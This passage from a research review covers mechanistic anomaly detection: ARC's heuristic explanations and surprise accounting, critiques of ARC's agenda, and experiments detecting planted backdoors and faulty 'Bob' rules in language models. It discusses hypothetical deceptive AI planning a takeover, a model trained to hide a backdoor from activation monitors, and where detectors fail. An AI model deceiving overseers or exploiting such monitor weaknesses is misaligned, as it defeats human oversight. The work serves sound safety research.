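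Suppose *f* = 2*u* + 2*t*, where *u* is 1 if the diamond is in place and *t* is 1 if a screen showing a diamond stands in front of the camera. In *D* the diamond is there half the time and there is never a screen, so *f* is either 0 or 2, with a mean of 1. Then a robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen. The score is 2, which is 1 above the mean. The normal reason contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1 and the screen contributes 2 × (1 − 0) = +2, so the whole increase comes from the screen, which played no part in *D*. A detector that used only the score could not distinguish this case from the half of the trusted examples that also score 2.

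Real networks don't have labelled terms that one can add up, and most of ARC's later work concerns what could replace them. The example also shows that a developer has to choose *f*, the behaviour whose causes matter, and be confident that *D* contains practically no tampering, but doesn't have to describe screens, fakes or hacked cameras.

A model can process an unusual input in the usual way. In Xu's example, a model learns to add during training and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, a MAD method should not flag them, although an OOD detector might. In the opposite case, a model misbehaves at random, once in a billion ordinary requests. The input for that request looks like all the others, so only the way the model processes it can reveal the failure.

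ARC also lists pairs of mechanisms that probably occur in ordinary language models. A model may have a story character answer a question incorrectly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because it thinks the character doesn't. It may agree that at least one of two statements is true because it believes the first, or because it believes the second. Both mechanisms in a pair produce the same text. ARC considered these pairs a more natural test than planted backdoors. They also show that many differences in mechanism are harmless, so flagging every difference would cause false alarms.

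### Heuristic explanations

Checking whether the normal reason still applies requires a definition of a reason. A mathematical proof about the network would be the strictest candidate, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions incidental to its behaviour. The tightest proof checks every possible input, which takes far too long. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, and the shortest shows only that the network is right at least 0% of the time.

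A heuristic explanation gives a best guess instead of a guarantee. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, which ARC calls the presumption of independence. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that one in ten is a zero. Such estimates are always open to revision, but ARC hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, whereas a proof has to cover the worst case for any structure that might exist.

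Xu gave Filan an example with two sensors. A camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report a diamond 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time. The diamond's presence explains the discrepancy because it causes both readings.

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one coin toss that lands heads carries one bit. The total is

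total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

where the first term counts the things in the explanation that happen to work out for no apparent reason. A long list of special cases therefore gets little credit, even if it fits perfectly.

ARC works through an example circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

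| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. Including the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and raises the probability of TRUE only slightly, to 0.78125. The last observation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing surprising remains.

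The third row improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth builds on it. A search that judged each step by its immediate gain would have had almost no basis for choosing the third row. This matters because ARC wants to find explanations automatically. It suggested giving an explanation adjustable parameters and reducing the total surprise by gradient descent, the same method of small improvements that trains the network. The search would run alongside the model's training so that it could account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoors.

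Even a good explanation of the trusted set may include some tampering, because a model can give tampering a small probability on every example. ARC proposed allowing for this with a constant *ε*, set above the share of bad reasons in the training set. Any group of reasons that explains at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour might then be the full set of good ones, and a new case passes only if every such group explains it.

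Suppose reasons A, B and C account for 60%, 39% and 1% of the cases in which a diamond appears, and *ε* is 2%. The good reasons might be A and B, or all three. If B produces a new picture, both groups explain it and the case passes. If C produces it, the group without C doesn't explain it, so the detector flags the case. But C may be rare and harmless. In ARC's extreme example, *ε* is one in a billion and a billion equally common, harmless mechanisms keep the diamond in view. The detector then cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering.

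### Doing without a formal explanation

Researchers can look for unusual reasons without first settling what an explanation is. Suppose they trace which parts of a network affect its output on inputs they know are free of tampering. They find parts that track the diamond and parts that draw the picture, and they leave the rest unexplained because it made no difference on those inputs. On an input with tampering, the traced parts no longer account for the output, and one of the unexplained parts affects it for the first time, which is enough to raise an alarm.

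This test does not use the labels that the researchers gave to the traced parts. A program could therefore do the tracing without producing anything a person can read, which may make the task much easier than interpretability. A simpler version also skips the tracing and uses any statistical description of the activations on trusted inputs, such as the Gaussian distributions used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Most experiments with MAD so far use roughly this kind of detector because it works on existing networks.

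An unusual activation need not indicate an unusual reason. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, gives two objections to plain outlier detection on activations. Some directions influence the model's behaviour much more than others, and an anomaly may not be a simple linear function of the activations. ARC's alternative is to find the features that causally explain the model's good performance on *D*, then look for outliers in those features. Such a feature might be the product of three activations.

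A Gaussian detector can miss a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Suppose that each of three activations is +1 or −1, and that their product is always +1 on normal inputs. Four combinations satisfy this: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If they are equally common, each activation has a mean of zero and no two are correlated. The combination (−1, −1, −1) never occurs on normal inputs, but its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is √3, the same as for the four normal combinations, so the detector would miss it. A detector that tracked the product would catch it, but knowing that the product matters requires the kind of explanation that the simpler approach does without.

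### When a correct response is new

A model may also need a new mechanism because the situation is new. Xu divides the problem into two cases. In the easier one, new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. Xu suggests that if a model has handled a million trusted examples without misbehaving, the detector can flag every mechanism absent from those examples and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs.

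That estimate depends on how many harmless mechanisms there are. With a billion equally common ones, a million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new input would look anomalous. The approach relies on models handling many different inputs with a limited number of mechanisms. Xu gives some reason to expect this, since a model that treated every input as a special case could hardly generalise.

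The harder case is an input of a new kind. Filan described a model that is trained until day 40, checks the date every day, and tries to take over on day 50. Xu answered that any argument for its good behaviour in training would have to include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the argument fails, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do next. But Xu admitted that the same rule would flag a model trained before 2024 when that year began, because the date would be new.

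They also discussed an AI journalist that has to cover an attempted coup unlike anything in its training. Xu would not want an alarm if it kept describing what its cameras showed, but if it started to invent events or conceal the coup, that would be a new mechanism. Filan doubted that this distinction would work, because a description abstract enough to cover every new problem an honest system might face could also cover a system that always waits for a chance to take over. That system's bad behaviour would then have the normal explanation.

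Xu's main answer was that the detector should examine only the steps from the state of the world to the camera picture, and ignore how the AI brought that state about. If a meteor threatens the Earth, for example, people want an AI to do whatever it takes to deflect it, however novel, but the reason they appear on camera afterwards should still be that they are alive. Filan tested this with a hypothetical devil who will leave the diamond alone only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall against robbers. One could leave the planning out of the analysis, but Filan pointed out that somebody would then have to find the boundary between planning and evaluation inside a trained network. Xu did not have a solution, and did not consider that particular version especially plausible.

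ARC's essay raised the same difficulty. A diamond can remain on camera because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If *D* contains no attempted thefts, stopping a thief is just as new as tampering, and the detector may flag both.

The essay proposes solving this with the correlation between sensors. Whether the diamond is undisturbed or well defended, the camera and the scale are both affected by the same fact, that the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers has to deceive each sensor separately. In Xu's version, an explanation must cover 99.9% of the variation in training, so it has to include the link from the diamond to both readings, but it can leave out the rare coincidence in which both sensors go wrong at once. If the readings on a new input agree only through that coincidence, the explanation doesn't account for their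 agreement, and the detector flags the input.

Two sensors would not be enough in practice, since a fake with the right look and weight would also be a common cause of both readings. ARC expects the real world to offer a far richer set of relationships. But it had mostly set this part aside in 2022, and Christiano's thoughts on it in the 2026 comments on *Returning to ARC* were still "far from a complete story".

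ARC's fallback is to accept the false alarms. For a deceptive model, flagging everything new for people to examine may be enough. That could be practical for a system whose work rarely changes, such as one that guards a vault. But a general-purpose assistant constantly encounters new situations, and checking all of them would use up much of the savings expected from automation.

### What an explanation costs and leaves out

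The most detailed criticism of the programme comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory team from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. ARC announced his posts on its own blog. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) focuses on whether anyone can find adequate explanations.

ARC's plan depends on the no-coincidence principle, its name for the idea that every surprising mathematical statement has, in the right formal language, an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its behaviour should have explanations too. Matolcsi finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. He is more worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and studying its weights will not reveal what caused those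 events. The explanation has to include such facts as givens, which ARC calls empirical regularities.

An explanation that may take facts as given needs a limit on which ones. "The model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a regularity in the data, but an explanation that took it as given would be useless for safety, because the good behavior could be deceptive and the explanation would not show it.

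A related problem is the computing power needed to find explanations. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better by most standards, but finding it means rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model itself never did. Matolcsi concludes that a search for such explanations could use arbitrarily more computing power than training, and might run out before it reached the facts relevant to deception. ARC hoped that a well-designed loss function, the score that the search tries to improve, would direct the search to the right questions. According to Matolcsi, nobody knew how to design one.

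Some explanations also have to refer to goals. People expect food in a shop because its employees are competent and stocking shelves is their job. But saying that a competent AI has the goal of keeping a diamond on camera explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, the explanation will have to include such goals, and Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide how many to allow.

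ARC researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them commented that false positives in MAD and empirical regularities were among the objections that worried him most. After further discussion, he agreed that no realistic application could avoid the question of regularities, since any model that raises alignment problems will have learned from real data.

Christiano gave a bolder reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2026. He wrote that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, including logical facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", which it was once willing to take as given. It would take only facts about data from the outside world as given, and should prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters. But the claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated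 as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it as a starting point.

On the resources required, he replies that ARC no longer has to choose which questions to explain. It wants a single explanation about as large as the model, perhaps a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter model, that would help answer any typical question about the model's behaviour. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which an estimator would handle by using more computing time. On goals, he agrees with Matolcsi that an aligned AI may fail to align the systems it builds, and he says that ARC's agenda offers no guarantee about those systems.

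The reply addresses Matolcsi's worry about where to draw the line, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the agenda much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The preference for simple facts is also untested on real networks. But the new version is easier to refute, because if ARC cannot explain a network whose inputs and tools are fully defined, it can no longer blame unexplainable facts about the world.

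### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC changed its immediate target in 2025. *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. For example, averaging 10,000 runs gives the frequency of a yes-or-no output to within about half a percentage point, so a structural method would have to be at least that accurate in the time those runs take. The explanation the method relies on may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. In the version meant for practical use, finding the explanation should take no longer than a constant multiple of the training time.

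Structure can help most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate this from about three million runs, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC wants such estimates for catastrophes too rare to show up in testing.

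The connection with MAD is what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, which has to follow from the network's structure. For example, a network might output 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, while the available explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would adjust its estimate only for the hundred tested inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects them with the untested ones. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), an outside critique, cites a similar rule from the ARC researcher Michael Winer, that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen. This rule matters when a deceptive model behaves perfectly in every test.

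So far the results concern much simpler networks. *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Winer, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a basic kind of untrained network without running any samples through it. The method follows approximate distributions of activations from layer to layer, and on sufficiently wide networks it needs substantially less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. When ARC opened a public contest in June 2026 to improve on such methods, it reported that they break down as networks get deeper. Winer's result is also for untrained networks, and training creates the structure that MAD is supposed to recognise.

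ARC's *AlgZoo* collects trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as test cases for explaining a network fully. ARC now defines an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, and it still uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks in the full sense it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

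Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to explain a model's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and train it based on those predictions. The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks a failure would quite possibly become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

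The original vault problem is a smaller part of this plan. ARC has done little recent work on defining training goals by the causes of what people observe, because Christiano thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all. In the meantime, he suggests using a future estimator to predict how likely it is that an incident would look terrible to someone who investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model begins an attempt to take over, even if nobody has described such an attempt beforehand. This requires a little more from the developer than the 2022 proposal did, because somebody has to specify the investigation and what counts as a terrible result. It also fails if the model could deceive the investigators, and in that case Christiano's plan would depend on solving the open problem of referring to the diamond itself.

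## Experiments on models with planted anomalies

To test a mechanistic anomaly detection method, researchers need to know which internal process produced each output. They can't know this for an ordinary model, so they train one to switch to a second, faulty procedure under certain conditions and check whether a detector flags the switch. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of detectors, most of them based on activations, on models that answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies by perturbing the model's weights, and they tested their method mainly on backdoors.

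### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning language models on questions with two possible answers. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. On addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's rule is to answer "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

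Bob is often right. Given "The man is asleep", he correctly says that "The man is not asleep" contradicts it, but he would wrongly say the same of "The man is not awake". Checking only his answers would pass the first one. A MAD method should flag both, because both come from the faulty rule.

Detectors learn from Alice's questions in the easiest quarter of a dataset, then have to separate Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. The design imitates an operator who can verify simple answers but not difficult ones, and it penalises a detector that treats every hard question as an anomaly. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.95 this way without training the detector on any of Bob's questions.

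That detector could separate normal from anomalous prompts by the name "Alice" alone, since it appeared in every normal prompt and no anomalous one. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set combines easy questions with the first four Alice-like names. The test set combines hard questions with the last twelve names of each kind, so it shares no names or questions with the trusted set. On Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. Detection got much worse on many tasks, so the earlier score probably came partly from the name itself.

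### Features, scores and two settings

An online detector has only the trusted set and evaluates each new case as it arrives. An operator needs this kind of detector when a dangerous failure must be caught the first time it happens. An offline detector also receives the whole test set, without labels showing which cases are anomalous. Offline detection suits lower-stakes settings, where an operator can collect suspicious behaviour over time and improve the detector.

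EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the work, explains why the offline setting may be easier. Bob always uses the same rule, so his cases can form a recognisable cluster. Having many anomalies would help much less if each were of a different kind. Anomalies are also common in the test set, but in deployment they might be one request in a million.

Each detector combines a set of features with a score. The main features were:

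- activations from the model's layers;
- features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE);
- the output of a normalising flow trained on the activations;
- attribution effects, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one replaced the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average.

The usual online score was the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around a case with how crowded it is around the case's neighbours. For the SAE, one score counts the features that are active on the new case but were never active on the trusted set.

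The best offline score, called quantum entropy, first rescales the data so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. If Bob's cases form a cluster some distance from Alice's, that direction will run from one cluster to the other.

### No detector worked everywhere

The table gives the AUROCs of the online detectors on each task, as an average over all detectors and for the best one.

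| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
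| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best detector was near perfect on arithmetic, but detection was close to chance for Llama on most other tasks. The "best" columns also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because an operator without examples of the anomaly couldn't know which detector to pick. On Mistral's implication task, for instance, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attribution effects and 0.51 with activations.

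Some of Llama's low scores arose because there was little for a detector to find. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. The science questions were also flawed, since "true" was the correct answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones.

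City populations and sentiment are the more serious failures, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on those tasks. The population task had an equally extreme imbalance between true and false, but that can't fully explain the failure, because Mistral's anomalies were easy to detect on the same data. Offline access hardly helped on Llama's population task, where quantum entropy reached only 0.54. Quantum entropy did better on sentiment, at 0.79 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral.

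EleutherAI developed the detectors on Mistral and held Llama out to validate them, so the results show how well methods chosen on one model carry over to another, which is close to what an operator would need to know. EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could evidently develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The group gave further work on MAD a lower priority.

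The success on modular addition with Mistral is suspicious for the opposite reason. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule there, yet the best detector separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. It must have responded to something other than the faulty reasoning, probably traces of the names. Elsewhere, detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. With Mistral's activations, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on cases of agreement and 0.79 on cases of disagreement. MAD is meant to work this way, since the detector does not depend on a wrong answer, but a detector that recognised only which group a name belongs to would produce the same pattern.

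### Better features added little

SAE features are closer to human concepts than raw activations, but counting unfamiliar ones did not reveal changes of method that the plain Mahalanobis distance missed. The two detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their results. On Llama, the SAE count had an average AUROC of 0.737, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had 0.741. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output also scored 0.737, whereas the flow's own probability density scored only 0.58.

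This result is limited evidence against SAEs in general. Johnston and colleagues used an SAE trained on Llama before it was fine-tuned, so the SAE may have had no feature for the newly learned rule. They also tried it at only a few layers.

Most activation-based results follow from one quantity, the separation between the two groups in the activations:

*S* = (distance between the Alice average and the Bob average)² / total variance

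No detector did well where *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama, the more capable model, had less separation than Mistral. If different ways of answering generally produce more similar activations in more capable models, detection will get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish such a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

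Attribution-based detectors provided some independent information. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed completely. On Llama's sentiment task, a related detector scored 0.74, while the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.49. But attribution was worse overall, and simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve on activations alone. Two attempts to detect Bob's errors more directly did even worse on Mistral: a probe trained on common misconceptions averaged 0.64, and a test of how easily rephrasing changed the model's answer averaged 0.51.

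### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues use influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how one example affects a model's behaviour on another. Researchers usually use these functions to find which training example caused an output. In functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues instead check whether any trusted example can account for the output. If none can, they treat that as a sign of an anomaly. To estimate influence, they adapt the method of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which samples many slightly different versions of a model's weights.

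The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set, and record the model's own output for the new input and for every reference example.
2. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, take a random walk through nearby weights. Each step adds noise, but also moves towards low loss on the sampling set and back towards *w*\*.
3. At every step, measure the loss on each recorded output, that is, how unlikely the altered model finds the original model's answer. Each input ends up with a series of losses.
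4. Compute the correlation between the new input's series and that of each reference example, and average the results. A low average marks an anomaly.

Suppose a trusted picture of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps, and a new picture of an airplane has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, as one would expect if both classifications depend on the same wing detector and get worse whenever the walk damages it. A picture of a cat with a trigger that makes the model answer "airplane" has losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. Their correlation with the trusted picture's losses is 0, although the model gives all three pictures the same label.

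The method does not use the activations and needs no correct labels for new inputs. However, the operator has to trust both the model's answers on the trusted set and the mechanisms that produce them.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work because a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, in which the weights can change a good deal without affecting performance on normal inputs. The mechanism must leave that performance intact, and a small change to the weights in a sharp direction quickly damages it.

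Let ∇ℓ(*z*) be the gradient of the loss on input *z*, which shows how that loss responds to each weight. Under a Gaussian approximation of the random walk, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is roughly

Cov[ℓ(*z*), ℓ(*z*′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(*z*′), with Σ = (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹

Here *H* is the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control how strongly the walk is pulled toward low loss and toward *w*\*, respectively. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

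The separation doesn't have to be complete, but small overlaps matter. Suppose a model has two weights, one sharp and one flat, and Σ gives them variances of 0.01 and 1. If a trusted input has gradient (1, 0) and a backdoored one has (0, 1), their correlation is 0. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0.1) instead, the covariance becomes 0.1 and the correlation 0.1/√0.02, or about 0.71. This small change has a large effect because the walk moves much further in the flat direction. A clean input with the same gradient as the trusted one would still have a correlation of 1 with it, so detection remains possible, but the margin is much smaller. Averaging over many trusted inputs helps if their overlaps with the backdoor point in different directions and cancel out.

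Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on a tiny network with about 12,500 weights that classifies shrunken images of handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions covered 90% of the clean gradients' energy (their squared length), while it took the 1,605 sharpest to cover 90% of the backdoored gradients' energy. Their theory predicts success when a measure combining overlap and flatness exceeds 1. The measure came to 1.15, so the prediction held, but narrowly. They acknowledge that the Gaussian approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may have a different geometry.

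### Results on backdoors

For image models, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with planted backdoors, and tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The score, called the Defense Effectiveness Rating, is

(drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing, and 0.95 if it lowers the attack success rate by 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. An offline version that also compared test inputs with one another averaged 0.97.

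The margin shrinks for rarer triggers. When attackers altered only 0.1% of training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing. The best way to combine correlations also varied between datasets, and on one combination two of the three online versions scored exactly 0.5. For each method that screens inputs, including their own, Keenan and colleagues picked the alarm threshold that gave the highest score. This is a fair way to compare methods, but an operator would have to set the threshold without seeing any attacks.

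The language-model tests used small models that respond normally unless a trigger makes them produce a fixed hostile sentence. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt. The complex trigger is a user biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table shows AUROCs, including those of Mahalanobis++, the version of Mahalanobis distance that first divides each activation vector by its length.

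| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, fully learned | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, fully learned | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The complex trigger is the most informative case. Many normal prompts also contain biographies, so little about the input is unusual, and the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based monitors, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and functional attribution scored 1.00. That training targeted the Mahalanobis distance and not functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker who knew about it.

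Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a quirky model, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used only addition, with the offline version and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Plain Mahalanobis distances had already reached 1.00 on addition under stricter conditions. Nobody has tested functional attribution on Llama's population or sentiment tasks, where the activation methods failed.

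Some evidence suggests that the method detects more than backdoors. In a model with two backdoors, the loss series of the two kinds of triggered input formed separate clusters. The offline version detected four kinds of adversarially altered images with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. On ordinary out-of-distribution detection, the method was competitive but not the best. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the online version scored 0.87 on out-of-distribution images that resembled it, compared with 0.91 for the nearest-neighbour method.

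### Costs and the trusted set

Functional attribution takes a lot of computation because it runs every input through hundreds or thousands of altered models. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took around 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would require about 300 H100s. In the image tests, 250 samples of the weights worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the computation could perhaps be cut to a quarter.

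Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap activation monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to functional attribution, which is more expensive. This would work well for the simple trigger. But an anomaly that passes the monitor never reaches the second check, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 would have to forward most of its traffic to catch most of the complex-trigger cases. The combination would therefore save the least money on the complex trigger, where functional attribution has the greatest advantage.

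The trusted set can be small. On one image backdoor, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. The set can also contain some kinds of errors. Detection hardly changed when 5% of the trusted images carried a different backdoor trigger, but when 5% carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 1.00 to 0.88 for one that groups examples by class. An operator who doesn't know which failure to expect can't easily check whether the trusted set already contains it.

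### From planted anomalies to natural ones

The quirky models and the backdoored language models are model organisms, which researchers train to show a behaviour they want to study. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unnatural traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. An AI agent that could use these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. The finding doesn't apply directly to MAD detectors, because they don't compare a model with its original, but it suggests that planted behaviour may stand out more than behaviour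 acquired through broad training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting an anomaly affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods and adjusting the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk in 41% of attempts on average. The rate fell to 16% when they passed the quirks on by training other models on the first models' outputs. Quirks also tended to be harder to find when they were worked into the model's original preference training. All these models have about a billion parameters, and the tools were tested on describing the quirk, not on detecting individual anomalous outputs.

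Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They propose checking that a model organism keeps its knowledge, its conversational quality and natural-looking reasoning and activations. Across 19 of the models from the *Lottery* project, a simple interpretability tool recovered quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. So we can't assume that every result on planted anomalies is too optimistic, because a detector that fails on a damaged model may work on a healthy one.

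Both MAD studies plant language-model anomalies by essentially one method, fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, so neither shows how much its scores depend on that choice. Bob's rules are simple, a name is enough to trigger them, and they take effect in about half of the test cases. If a detector misses them, there is still little reason to expect it to catch subtler and rarer failures.

The successes are harder to extend to natural failures. For functional attribution, this is because the argument about flat directions assumes a mechanism that doesn't interfere with normal operation, such as a backdoor. A model that flatters its users may do so through the same mechanisms that make it polite and helpful. Changing the weights would then affect flattering and ordinary answers together, so their losses would remain correlated.

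Testing on natural failures would require reliably labeled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, because a case can be used to evaluate a detector only if we are confident whether it is deceptive or honest. They consider several proposed workarounds valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

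## Monitors calibrated only on safe examples

Two one-class monitors from 2026 were fitted to safe examples. One runs before the language model starts writing its response, and the other runs after the response is finished.

### Changes from layer to layer

Min and colleagues call their monitor Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting. They expect activations to change smoothly between layers on ordinary prompts, and to jump when a backdoor trigger, a jailbreak or an injected instruction diverts the model. The monitor looks for such jumps only at the last token of the prompt:

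1. Subtract each layer's activations *h* from those of the next layer: *δ*_ℓ = *h*_ℓ₊₁ − *h*_ℓ. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer.
2. Standardise each number by its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on 200 clean examples, then take the length of the resulting vector: *s*_ℓ = ‖(*δ*_ℓ − *μ*_ℓ) / *σ*_ℓ‖.
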